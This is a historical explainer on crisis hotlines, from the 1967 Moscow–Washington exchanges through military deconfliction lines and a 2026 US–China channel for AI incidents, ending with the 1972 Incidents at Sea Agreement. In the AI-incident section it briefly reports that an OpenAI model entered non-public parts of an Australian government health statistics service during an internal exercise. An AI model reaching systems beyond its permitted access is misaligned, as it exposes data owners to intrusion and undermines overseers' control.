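| 11:31 a.m. | Kosygin | We have reached Damascus; fighting continues at Kuneitra |
| 11:58 a.m. | Johnson | The fighting seems to be ending |

Thompson checked the Russian original to confirm that it contained the word "military". In the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, CIA director Richard Helms recalled people speaking in the lowest voices he had ever heard at such a meeting. The advisers worried that Kosygin might be testing them, and that too polite an answer would look like backing down. Johnson sent a calm reply anyway, with no counterthreat. Kosygin had left room for such a reply by ending his message with a request for Johnson's views.

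According to the recorded times, Kosygin's second message left Moscow only five minutes after Washington began sending the reply he was answering. That reply took more than two minutes to transmit, so either he dictated his answer at the machine or one of the clocks was wrong. If the times are right, he gave up nearly all the thinking time that written messages were meant to provide.

Each leader knew only part of what was happening on the battlefield. Moscow was in touch with Damascus, where the United States no longer had an embassy, and Washington was in touch with Israel. Johnson passed on to Kosygin Israeli assurances that the firing had stopped, but his own advisers thought the Israelis were probably still advancing. At about ten o'clock Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, told the Israeli ambassador that if the assurances were false, "our credibility with the Russians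 would suffer". The tension eased when Johnson's advisers, watching the Security Council on television, heard that Israel regarded the ceasefire as in effect. They included this in his second message.

Simon and Simon see another danger in the speed of that morning's exchange. While the leaders were writing to each other, the KGB told Boris Sedov, one of its officers at the Soviet embassy in Washington, to find out informally how the Americans would respond if Soviet forces intervened. Sedov arranged lunch with Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official he already knew. By the time they ate, the crisis had passed. If the exchange had gone badly, the Soviet leaders would have had to decide what to do before hearing what Garthoff could have told them about American resolve.

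The exchange did not go badly, so this is a warning about what could have happened. The hotline did not delay Sedov's lunch, and without it the Politburo might have had to decide with neither the information from the lunch nor Johnson's answers. Still, a leader who can get a reply within the hour may stop waiting for anything slower, and some of the best information in a crisis arrives slowly. Simon and Simon point out that the same haste can shut out allies, because the two superpowers may settle a matter before the countries it concerns have a say.

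### Johnson's verdict and McNamara's

Johnson and Kosygin met at Glassboro, New Jersey, less than two weeks after the war. Johnson praised Kosygin for opening communication over the hotline, and said that as a result they had "managed to alleviate the situation". Simon and Simon find his praise only partly justified. They think Moscow treated the line as one diplomatic tool among many, useful for sharing facts and stating demands, but also for stalling, assigning blame and making threats. Kosygin's remarks at Glassboro support this view. When Johnson suggested yearly summits, Kosygin declined, saying Johnson could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk.

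McNamara remembered the exchange of 10 June as far more menacing. In a 1986 book on the nuclear age that Miller quotes, he summed up Kosygin's message as "if you want war, you will get war". He wrote that Johnson thought the moment called for toughness, and ordered the Sixth Fleet close to the Syrian coast to signal American determination. Helms tells a similar story, but in his version McNamara proposed the move while Johnson was out of the room, and Johnson approved it when he returned. Helms had pointed out that Soviet submarines following the fleet would report the turn to Moscow immediately.

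The two verdicts are more compatible than they first appear, because Johnson sent reassurance by one route and a warning by another, and he could expect Kosygin to notice both. It is less clear whether the warning had any effect. The written order to the fleet, which repeated McNamara's earlier telephone instructions, is timed at 11:22 a.m., nine minutes before Kosygin's last message. It called for moderate speed and kept the ships more than a hundred miles from Syria. Simon and Simon, following earlier research by Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez, conclude that the order went out too late to make a difference. Some doubt remains because nobody recorded when McNamara made his call.

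### Notices, reassurance, pressure and threats

In June 1967, leaders used the hotline to notify, reassure, pressure and threaten. Kosygin notified Johnson that he had contacted Damascus. Johnson combined notification with reassurance in his message about the Liberty, telling Kosygin what had happened and what the United States did not intend to do. In most of his nine messages, Kosygin pressed Johnson to restrain Israel. He threatened only once to act if that did not happen, but Americans who were in the room remembered the threat for decades.

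The other documented uses are less substantial, and several were closer to pressure than to anything Kennedy had described in 1963. Some histories count an American notice to Moscow of Kennedy's assassination that November as the first use. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on June 1967 calls Kosygin's opening text the "first substantive message" on the line, and Michael Bohn, a former director of the White House Situation Room, told the Associated Press that it was the first use in crisis mode. Neither description rules out an earlier notice sent by staff about the assassination.

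After the Six-Day War, the leaders did not use the hotline for four years. They used it again in December 1971, during a war between India, which Moscow backed, and Pakistan, which Washington backed. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, recalled drafting a hotline message "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Nixon told Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, that time was short if they were to avoid "consequences neither of us want". Miller remarks that the hotline's creators had not intended this use.

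In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and the superpowers again backed opposite sides, in what became one of their most dangerous crises after Cuba. Brezhnev used the hotline on 23 October to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire that Moscow and Washington had arranged. The next evening he sent a more alarming message, warning that the Soviet Union might send troops to Egypt on its own. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, read that message to Kissinger by telephone instead of it going over the hotline. American forces around the world went on higher alert that night.

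After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter used the hotline to protest, though it was too late to prevent the invasion. He later called the message the toughest of his presidency. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, a claim Carter publicly called false. Bohn has also documented uses by Ronald Reagan. Histories usually connect the Reagan-era messages with Lebanon and Poland, but their texts are not public the way the 1967 texts are. Bohn says presidents preferred to telephone from the early 1990s on.

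On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration sent Moscow a warning about the hacking of American election systems, probably through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers rather than the hotline. The centers are a lower-level link that opened in 1988 and carries missile-test notices. Some press reports described the message as a call on the "red phone", but more detailed reports had it going through the centers. The two links are easy to confuse because the same army ground station in Maryland handles both. In June 2013 the two governments had agreed to add a channel for cybersecurity incidents, to keep misunderstandings about them from escalating.

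### A crisis nobody can rerun

Johnson's claim that the hotline eased the crisis is hard to test because nobody can observe June 1967 without the hotline. The best evidence comes from cases where two channels carried similar news at the same time. On 8 June, a hotline message reached Kosygin before news from a telephone call that had started an hour earlier. On 6 June, Kosygin's hotline messages moved faster than his own embassy traffic, which put him at a disadvantage. These comparisons show that the hotline was faster, and that faster contact between leaders could help or hurt, depending on how well the rest of a government kept up.

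The June 1967 messages do not show that the hotline prevented a war. There are several possible reasons the fighting in Syria stopped on 10 June: Israel had taken the Golan Heights and was ready to halt, Washington was pressing it hard to do so, and Moscow may have been bluffing. Simon and Simon give most of the credit to level-headed American officials. The hotline carried both Kosygin's threat and the calm American reply. If he had sent his ultimatum through an embassy, it might have arrived after the fighting had ended and frightened nobody. Or he might have felt unable to wait for an answer and simply moved troops. Both outcomes are plausible, and no document can show which would have happened.

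The sample is also lopsided. Only one of the 11 episodes has properly open records, the Soviet side of that episode is mostly guesswork, and the two men who praised the hotline at Glassboro had every reason to be polite about it. We can still say with some confidence that the hotline can get a fact to a rival leader within minutes, and that this is most useful when the fact is simple and the rival can check it, but we can't tell from the record how many wars it prevented, if any.

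### The link since 2022

Outsiders know even less about recent use. In *Ukraine war* (2023), DW asked the German historian Bernd Greiner whether the two governments had used the hotline since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and he answered, "We don't know." Governments do not disclose such messages. Greiner's account of the past needs some caution, because he also said that the leaders had never used the text link in an acute crisis, which the declassified messages of 1967 contradict.

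In November 2024 Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, told reporters that a secure line between the Russian and American presidents existed and could carry video, but that it was not in use at the time. He seems to have meant that the presidents were not speaking over it; operators can still exchange test messages when leaders are not using the line. Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin resumed direct contact in February 2025 with a telephone call that both governments announced.

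Greiner was more worried about the levels below the presidents. By 2023, contact between the two armed forces and between diplomats had virtually ended, and he thought this made the situation different from even the height of the Cold War. In 1967, Goldberg and Fedorenko worked out the ceasefire in New York while their leaders exchanged short notes. Without people like them, the leaders would have had to bargain over the hotline themselves.

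## Why are some later hotlines used daily and others left unanswered?

Many other hotlines connect officers and officials rather than presidents, with very different results. During the war in Syria, American and Russian officers telephoned each other several times a day. Chinese officials have left American calls unanswered when Washington most wanted to talk. North Korea has repeatedly cut and restored its lines to the South. Indian and Pakistani generals used their hotline to end four days of fighting in May 2025.

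| Line | Who staffs it | Main purpose | What staff may do on their own | Political cost of answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Russia, over Syria | Duty officers at two air bases | Keeping aircraft apart | Exchange places and times, pass on warnings | Low |
| US–China, defense | Staff who set up calls between ministers or commanders | Explaining incidents | Very little | High when Beijing is protesting |
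| North–South Korea | Liaison officials, military duty officers | Notices, arranging talks, keeping ships apart | Make routine checks | High for the North when it is protesting |
| India–Pakistan | The two heads of military operations | Complaints about firing across the line dividing Kashmir | Exchange complaints; a ceasefire needs political approval | Low in most weeks, high during fighting |

### Ten or twelve calls a day over Syria

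Russia began bombing in Syria on 30 September 2015, where American pilots were already flying. It gave notice about an hour beforehand, when a Russian general came to the American embassy in Baghdad and asked the Americans to stay out of the way. Three weeks later the two defense ministries signed a memorandum on flight safety and opened a deconfliction line, a working-level link through which forces in the same area tell each other where they are and what they are doing. It connected the American air operations center at Al Udeid in Qatar with the Russian base at Hmeimim in Syria. According to press reports in 2017, the line carried ten or twelve calls a day.

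The officers on the line could say where their aircraft would be without first asking their capitals, and they left larger questions to generals. Congress had restricted cooperation with Russia after it seized Crimea, and the Pentagon insisted that the calls were deconfliction, not cooperation. That narrow description made it politically easy to use the line.

Russia announced twice in 2017 that it was suspending the arrangement, in April after American cruise missiles hit a Syrian air base and in June after an American fighter shot down a Syrian plane. On the day of the second announcement, General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the two operations centers were still talking. Russian officers kept answering despite Moscow's public protests because a collision would have killed Russian pilots as well as American ones.

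The line could fail despite frequent use. On 17 September 2016 coalition aircraft bombed Syrian government troops near Deir ez-Zor after mistaking them for Islamic State fighters. A Russian officer called to stop the attack, but his usual American contact was away from the telephone and he chose to wait for him. Having a familiar contact normally helps, but here it led to a delay that American investigators later put at 27 minutes, during which the pilots carried out 15 of their 37 strikes. The Americans had also given the Russians the wrong location beforehand.

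The line could also carry false information. In February 2018, a force that included Russian mercenaries advanced on an American-backed position in eastern Syria. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis later told senators that the Russian command had assured the Americans that the fighters were not its own. After this assurance, American aircraft and artillery destroyed much of the force. The assurance was misleading at best, but it may have prevented something worse because it let both governments treat the battle as one that did not involve the Russian army.

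### Calls that Beijing did not take

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane off Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on the island with 24 people aboard. Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador and a retired admiral, spent roughly twelve hours trying to reach someone in authority. The telephone link between presidents that China and the United States had agreed on in 1998 did not help.

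Almost all the urgency was on the American side. China already had the plane and the crew, whom it held for eleven days. Its leaders had reason to wait, because they needed an account from commanders who might be at fault and had to agree on a position before any official spoke. An officer who answered the telephone too early could have contradicted them.

The American and Chinese defense ministries opened a secure telephone link in 2008, but it did not ensure that calls were answered. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained that a hotline to China had rung for hours in an empty room. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and Beijing declined. Five days later a Chinese spokesman said China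 had chosen not to take the call because American conduct had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation.

Chinese commanders do take calls when the caller can offer something they want. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack, and General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming. The two spoke again in January 2021.

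Even calls between the US and Chinese presidents begin with staff work. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, told the Council on Foreign Relations that staff sometimes negotiate directly with Beijing for hours and sometimes pass messages through the embassies. They can arrange an urgent call quickly, but other calls take weeks or months. These calls are a poor way to deliver a warning because both sides must first agree to hold them.

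### The same telephone on different days

The first direct line between North and South Korea opened in 1971. Miller notes that when the North challenged the sea boundary in December 1973, a crisis group in Washington debated at length whether the hotline should be "activated", and eventually recommended it.

In recent years North and South Korean officials made routine calls every morning and afternoon, much like the hourly tests between Washington and Moscow, but the North repeatedly stopped answering. It cut the lines in June 2020 over leaflets that activists in the South were sending over the border by balloon. It restored them in July 2021, then stopped answering two weeks later in protest at American–South Korean exercises. It resumed the calls that October, stopped again in April 2023, and was still not answering more than two years later.

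During that silence the North Korean army kept using a separate border telephone line to the United Nations Command, the American-led body that helps to supervise the 1953 armistice. On 9 October 2024 the North told the American side by telephone that it was about to cut roads and railways to the South and fortify the area. It said it was calling to prevent misjudgment and accidental conflict. North Korean officers therefore had a use for warnings and the authority to send one, but Pyongyang refused contact with Seoul.

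Use of the India–Pakistan line varies less from year to year but can change within days. The two armies' directors general of military operations have had a hotline since the 1971 war and normally speak every Tuesday. They kept to this schedule even in the last week of April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. On 7 May India struck what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan. Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, the Indian director, said he tried to reach his counterpart that day to explain the strikes, but that the Pakistani side brusquely refused and told him to expect a severe response.

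Three days later, after both sides had hit each other's air bases, the Pakistani director, Major General Kashif Abdullah, telephoned Ghai at 3:35 p.m. Indian time. They agreed that all firing would stop at 5 p.m. American officials had been pressing both governments, and India and the United States still disagree about how much that mattered. The two governments, rather than the generals, had probably already decided on the ceasefire. The generals' line let the two sides set the time quickly and talk again two days later, after each had accused the other of violations.

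### Need, habit, authority and refusal

Daily operational need best explains why the Syria hotline was used so often. American and Russian pilots shared the same airspace, and each call helped both sides. Need does not explain why the Korean hotlines have gone unanswered, since two large armies face each other there every day and patrol boats meet near a disputed sea boundary.

Regular use helps a line work once someone answers, because the staff know the procedure and each other. The Institute for Security and Technology has argued that it also builds trust. That may be true among operators, but North Korea cut the Korean lines despite twice-daily calls, and Ghai could not get a hearing on 7 May after years of Tuesday calls.

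Officers respond faster when they have the authority to speak for themselves. A colonel authorized to say "your aircraft is close to ours" can do so in seconds, while a Chinese officer who must wait for his leaders may take a day. Such waiting probably explains some of China's silence in 2001. It doesn't explain February 2023, when the defense ministry itself declined the call, and it doesn't explain North Korea's silence well either.

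Those cases are better explained by governments refusing calls to send a signal. A protesting government can show displeasure by not answering and lose almost nothing, while answering may look at home like acceptance of what the other side did. Silence becomes more harmful to the government when it endangers its own forces, as it would have in Syria. The India–Pakistan calls are the best evidence for this explanation, because the line, the generals and the weekly habit were the same on 7 May and 10 May, but by 10 May Pakistan had hit back and both governments had reason to stop.

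These are a few cases picked for their differences, so they cannot show how common each cause is. They do suggest that a line used only for emergencies is the easiest to refuse, because every call comes when one side is angry.

Regular use of a hotline does not guarantee that a government will volunteer bad news, either. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan during maintenance. It hit nobody. India had a hotline to the right Pakistani general but did not use it promptly. It publicly admitted the error two days later, after Pakistan had described the flight in detail.

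### Does a safety line encourage risk?

Chinese officials have a more principled reason than pique for objecting to a crisis line with the United States. American ships and aircraft operate close to China, while Chinese ones rarely operate close to the United States. In their view, a reliable line would make the American operations safer and therefore more frequent. Chinese analysts sometimes compare such a line to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, Li Shangfu, then China's defense minister, said the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and fighters to stay away.

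Under some conditions, a hotline can increase danger by making governments more willing to take risks. Suppose a surveillance flight brings the government that sends it 1 unit of benefit, and a clash that got out of hand would do it 100 units of harm. If each flight carries a 2 percent chance of such a clash, the expected harm is 2 units, and a careful government doesn't send the flight. A good hotline that cuts the chance to 0.5 percent lowers the expected harm to 0.5 units. The government now sends the flight, and the chance of a clash rises from zero to 0.5 percent. But if the flight brings 3 units of benefit, the government sends it with or without the hotline, and the hotline cuts the chance of a clash by three-quarters. In that case, the hotline would have to make flights about four times as frequent before it did net harm.

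So the dispute is over whether commanders fly more because a hotline exists. The United States answers that the flights are lawful and will continue with or without a line, and that tension is a reason to talk. Austin told the same conference that dialogue "is not a reward" but a necessity. Some evidence supports him. The United States resumed surveillance flights off China about five weeks after the 2001 collision, without a better link in place. The lack of dialogue did not restrain Chinese pilots either. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft between the autumns of 2021 and 2023, more than in the previous decade. For over a year of that period, China had suspended several military dialogues in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. However, this is only one side's count, and nobody knows how either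 air force would have behaved with a dependable line.

Some Americans also have doubts about a hotline with China. Miller cites Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, who warned in 2020 that it could carry propaganda and deception and might even intensify a crisis.

### A channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up another hotline, for accidents involving AI. Christian Ruhl had proposed one in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), shortly after officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The governments held no further official talks on AI for more than two years, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), which gives a Chinese view from Tsinghua University. President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026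 to restart the talks.

US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept export controls on AI chips out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the system as one for incidents that threaten national security and lists mistrust among the obstacles.

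Within a week, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced an agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts. The White House promised "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's preferred name for AI, super intelligence. China's State Council used nearly the same sentence but wrote "AI". Both also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gave the same two commitments.

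Some reporters compared the channel to the Cold War red telephone. It would let officials from two governments tell each other about AI systems, but it would not connect AI agents.

Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. As Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarizes it, the channel would let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving "its models". Each country would be reporting its own accidents, which CIA analysts in 1961 had thought the clearest use for a telephone to Moscow. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails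 because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The seat-belt objection could apply here too if a promise to report accidents made either government more relaxed about the risks its companies take.

Most of the details the channel needs to work are undecided, or at least unpublished. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found the same gaps on 17 November. Public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, a government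 could mistake a technical event for an attack.

The threshold for sending a message matters more here than it did in 1963. The Moscow–Washington memorandum never defined an emergency, but a head of government decided when to write. A duty officer with an incident report needs to know whether to send it. OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that there is no evidence the model reached individual patients' records. Neither Washington nor Beijing has said whether a similar intrusion into a Chinese ministry would call for an alert. Private companies also run most of the leading models, so an American official could report only what a company had already told the government.

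Even with a clear threshold, sending an alert would be embarrassing and might reveal what a model can do. India's two days of silence about its missile suggest that a government may delay speaking up when it is at fault. EconoTimes also cites Kyle Chan of Brookings, who would begin by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

Several proposals would create routine business for the line before a crisis. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a lightweight but formal mechanism for notices and information sharing. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, want a standing dialogue modeled partly on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides benefit. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute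 for Security and Technology likewise call for "a habit of talking" in *Before the first AI crisis*. The Korean lines suggest that habit will not be enough if one government wants to make a point by not answering. Regular exchanges about testing methods would at least give both sides a benefit they would lose by cutting off contact.

The September summit dealt with the older military problem separately. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Beijing said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and crisis prevention between their armed forces, but its one-page statement gave few details. Officers from both sides met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for the fourth session of a working group on the subject. They discussed how to carry out what the presidents had agreed and how to avoid miscalculation, a Chinese spokesman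 said, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). He did not mention a signed text or say whether a Chinese officer may now answer an American call without first asking permission.

As of November 17, the governments had not announced a date for the AI talks promised for that month. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later on friendly terms, with AI chips and export controls still in dispute. It is not clear from the public record whether officials held the talks before the month ended, or whether anyone is yet on duty at either end of the channel. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

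## What did the 1972 agreement require of ships and aircraft?

The Incidents at Sea Agreement was mostly a standing protocol, a set of rules that two parties agree on in advance and that apply automatically whenever they meet. A hotline, by contrast, is useful only once someone calls and someone else answers.

### Shadowing, shouldering and mock attacks

On 9 May 1967 a Soviet destroyer began shadowing an American carrier group in the Sea of Japan, following its ships to watch, photograph and listen to them. The American escorts tried to keep it away from the carrier, USS Hornet, by shouldering, which means steering up against another ship to make it turn away.

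The destroyer USS Walker took over this job the next morning. The naval historian David Winkler describes what happened in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (2016). In two hours an observer counted fourteen approaches to within 100 yards, two of them to within fifty feet. At 11:06 the hulls rubbed together for about a minute. Nobody seemed to be hurt. The contact tore an antenna and mangled a paint locker on the Walker, and it left a boat dangling over the Soviet ship's side.

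On 11 May a second Soviet destroyer tried to get past the Walker to the carrier and turned across its bow. The American watch officer signaled "You are standing into danger" and "Do not cross ahead of me", and sounded six short blasts on the whistle. The ships collided anyway, leaving each with a small hole above the waterline. Within two minutes the Soviet ship flashed a message accusing the Walker's captain of breaking the rules of the road, the international traffic rules for ships at sea. The captain thought nobody could have composed it so quickly and concluded that the Soviets had planned the ramming. Twenty minutes later the Walker replied that the Soviet ship had broken Rule 21 by not holding its course and speed.

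So each captain was accusing the other of breaking the same rules. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the commander of the Soviet navy, told the newspaper Izvestia that the Walker had hit both ships on purpose, having already lowered fenders to protect its side. An American inquiry cleared the Walker's captain. Streifer and Sabitov (2020), in *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision*, argue that the US Navy misidentified the first Soviet ship. They rely on the memoir of its captain, who commanded the Veskii, not the Besslednyi. The two ships had apparently carried the same hull number, 022, at different times.

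Diplomats exchanged protests, and nobody used the hotline. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, suggested that American captains be allowed to use their weapons. Gorshkov replied in print that it was easy to imagine what would follow if warships started shooting whenever they collided.

A year later, on 25 May 1968, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber flew very low past the carrier USS Essex off Norway. Commander Russ Dickens, waiting in his plane on the catapult, saw only the top of the bomber's tail pass ahead of him because the rest of the aircraft was below the flight deck. About two miles out, the bomber banked, touched the water with a wingtip and crashed, killing everyone aboard. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *A Brief History of U.S. Navy Cold War Aviation Incidents* confirms the outline of this account.

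The Americans were afraid that Moscow would think they had shot the plane down. As Winkler recounts in Station HYPO's *The time a Soviet TU-16 (BADGER) bomber crashed into the sea* (2026), they sent Washington an urgent message to pass on to the Soviet authorities. A hundred miles away, the destroyer USS Warrington flagged down a Soviet destroyer and gave it the same news. The Soviet ship came to the Essex, and Commander Edward Day took the airmen's remains across in a small boat. American aircraft flew overhead in tribute, and the Soviet ship fired a salute.

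A low pass like this one is hard to tell from the beginning of an attack. According to a Russian film about the crash, the bomber was flying at 500 kilometers an hour, fast enough to cover the last five kilometers to a ship in 36 seconds. Soviet crews also aimed weapons in mock attacks, fired flares, and blinded American officers with searchlights, according to Winkler's paper in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996).

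The Americans harassed Soviet ships too. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who led the US Navy in the early 1970s, had once played what he called "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken" with a Soviet frigate in the Baltic. He admitted that the game required both sides to take part. Gorshkov complained of American jets buzzing Soviet cargo ships.

### Two rounds of talks, run by the navies

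The United States proposed talks on safety at sea in the spring of 1968. A summary by the Federation of American Scientists dates the proposal to March, while Winkler, citing a State Department memorandum, dates it to 16 April. Moscow did not take up the proposal until 10 November 1970, when a Soviet foreign ministry official told the American embassy that "competent organs" were ready to meet.

The evening before, a Soviet destroyer had crossed in front of the British carrier Ark Royal in the Mediterranean during flying operations. The carrier struck it, and two Soviet sailors died. American diplomats wondered at the time whether the collision had prompted the reply. Winkler rejects the idea because no government bureaucracy reacts overnight. He thinks the timing had more to do with two American generals whose plane had strayed into Soviet Armenia. Moscow was about to release them, and accepting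 the talks was a convenient friendly gesture.

Winkler finds the underlying reasons in the Soviet navy's rapid growth. At a reception in Leningrad in October 1971, an American delegate, Captain Robert Congdon, met a young Soviet commander so nervous that his hands shook. A senior Soviet captain took Congdon aside and explained that the navy had given its new missile ships to officers in their early thirties and worried that some lacked the maturity or shiphandling skill for the job. This is Congdon's paraphrase from two decades later. Winkler thinks the Soviets also wanted to protect their growing merchant fleet and to have the Americans treat their navy as an equal.

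The first round of talks took place in Moscow in October 1971 and the second in Washington in May 1972. John Warner, a civilian, led the American delegation, first as under secretary and then as secretary of the navy, but naval staffs did most of the work. When Warner's plane landed in Moscow, his hosts assured him that he would not face the usual obstacles, because the talks would be navy-run.

William D. Smith's encyclopedia entry, *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits this arrangement for the speed of the talks, which took only two sessions of nine days each. The staffs treated the subject as practical and kept it away from political attention. Foreign ministries could have argued for years over who was to blame for the Walker collisions, but officers who had stood on a bridge in such encounters could instead discuss which maneuvers made a collision likely. They would also have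 to turn whatever they agreed into orders for their own fleets. Politicians still followed the talks. Warner sent the president a report on the first round, according to a White House memorandum of 4 November 1971 (CIA, *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, 1971).

The Soviet navy had its own reason to keep control, because it ranked low among the armed services and no other Soviet service had a direct relationship with its American counterpart.

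In an often-repeated story from Winkler, Day, by then a captain and the American negotiator on aviation, was making no progress with his Soviet counterpart, General Nikolai Vishensky. Day told him about the Essex crash and the bodies he had returned. Vishensky became emotional and said that one of them was his son, and the two men worked well together from then on. The detail about the son is unconfirmed. McKinney (2019), reviewing Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*, complains that Winkler interviewed nearly everyone who mattered on the American side but used almost no Russian sources.

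Warner and Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, exactly four years after the crash, during President Nixon's summit with Brezhnev.

### How close is too close?

By the end of the Moscow round, the delegations agreed on most things but not on distance. The Soviets wanted the agreement to set fixed minimum distances between the two sides' ships and aircraft. A fixed minimum is attractive to a navy worried about its young captains, because an inexperienced officer can follow it and both navies can check a radar plot afterwards to see whether he did.

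The Americans refused, and Winkler gives two reasons. Naval intelligence wanted to get close to Soviet ships. American warships let visitors aboard during hundreds of visits to foreign ports, but Soviet ships were much less accessible, so the Americans thought they would lose more from a ban on close approaches. The United States was also in talks on the law of the sea and did not want to set an awkward precedent. Winkler does not say which precedent, but the worry was probably that a fixed distance would close off a moving area of ocean around every warship.

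A fixed minimum distance also posed a seamanship problem, because no single distance is safe in every encounter. Two destroyers heading straight for each other, each at 25 knots, close a gap of 1,000 yards in about 36 seconds. The same ships on parallel courses at equal speed could stay 500 yards apart all day. A published limit might also encourage a bold pilot to fly up to it.

The Soviets gave way on fixed distances, and the agreement set a general standard of conduct. Ships must remain "well clear to avoid risk of collision", and the officer on the spot judges how far that is in the conditions. The weakness of this standard is that two officers can honestly judge differently, and their navies may still disagree afterwards about who was right. To make the compromise easier to accept, the negotiators created a committee to consider "the practical workability of concrete fixed distances".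 The Soviets raised the subject again at later annual meetings, but the Americans never changed their position. Some American participants later told Winkler that the Soviet proposal had probably been an honest attempt to solve a real problem.

Russia still wants fixed distances. In 2016 Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, who chaired the defense committee of the Russian parliament, complained that the agreement did not specify how close the two sides could come to each other. Moss, a historian at the US Naval War College, suggested in a 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute that it may be time to set distances for aircraft, because radar and satellite navigation make them easy to measure and surveillance no longer requires getting so close. He also noted that American captains must defend their ships against hostile intent, which is hard to judge when a jet passes at deck height.

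Britain and Russia compromised between the two positions when they revised their own incidents agreement in 2021. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol of amendments to the Agreement* (2021) would require their ships to communicate when they come within two nautical miles of each other by day, or three at night or in poor visibility, but would not forbid them to come closer. The protocol had not taken effect when Britain published it.

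### The text, article by article

The agreement is short, with ten articles. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) lists the agreement's main provisions alongside those of later agreements.

**Articles I and II** apply the agreement to warships, naval auxiliaries (supply and support ships) and crewed military aircraft, and require captains to observe the international collision rules strictly. Captains were already bound by those rules, but now each navy had promised the other directly that its captains would obey them. Both sides also recognized their freedom to operate on the high seas, so neither could use the agreement to demand that the other leave.

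**Article III** contains most of the rules for ships. Apart from the general duty to stay well clear, it deals with particular kinds of harassment:

- Ships near the other side's formation must not maneuver in a way that hinders it. The Soviet destroyers had tried to push through the Hornet's screen of escorts in 1967.
- Formations must not maneuver through busy areas where an international traffic scheme is in force.
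- Ships on surveillance must keep a distance that avoids any risk of collision, and must not end up "embarrassing or endangering the ships under surveillance". At sea, to embarrass a ship means to hamper its movements.
- Ships must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side. Nor may they launch objects toward its ships or light up their bridges. A searchlight in the eyes at night can leave an officer unable to see where he is steering.
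- Ships must not get in the way of others that are launching or landing aircraft, or taking on fuel and supplies while under way.
- Ships exercising with submerged submarines must show the proper warning signals.

The third rule made shadowing safer for the ship being followed. It also treated shadowing as a normal activity that could continue, since neither navy would have given up its right to watch the other.

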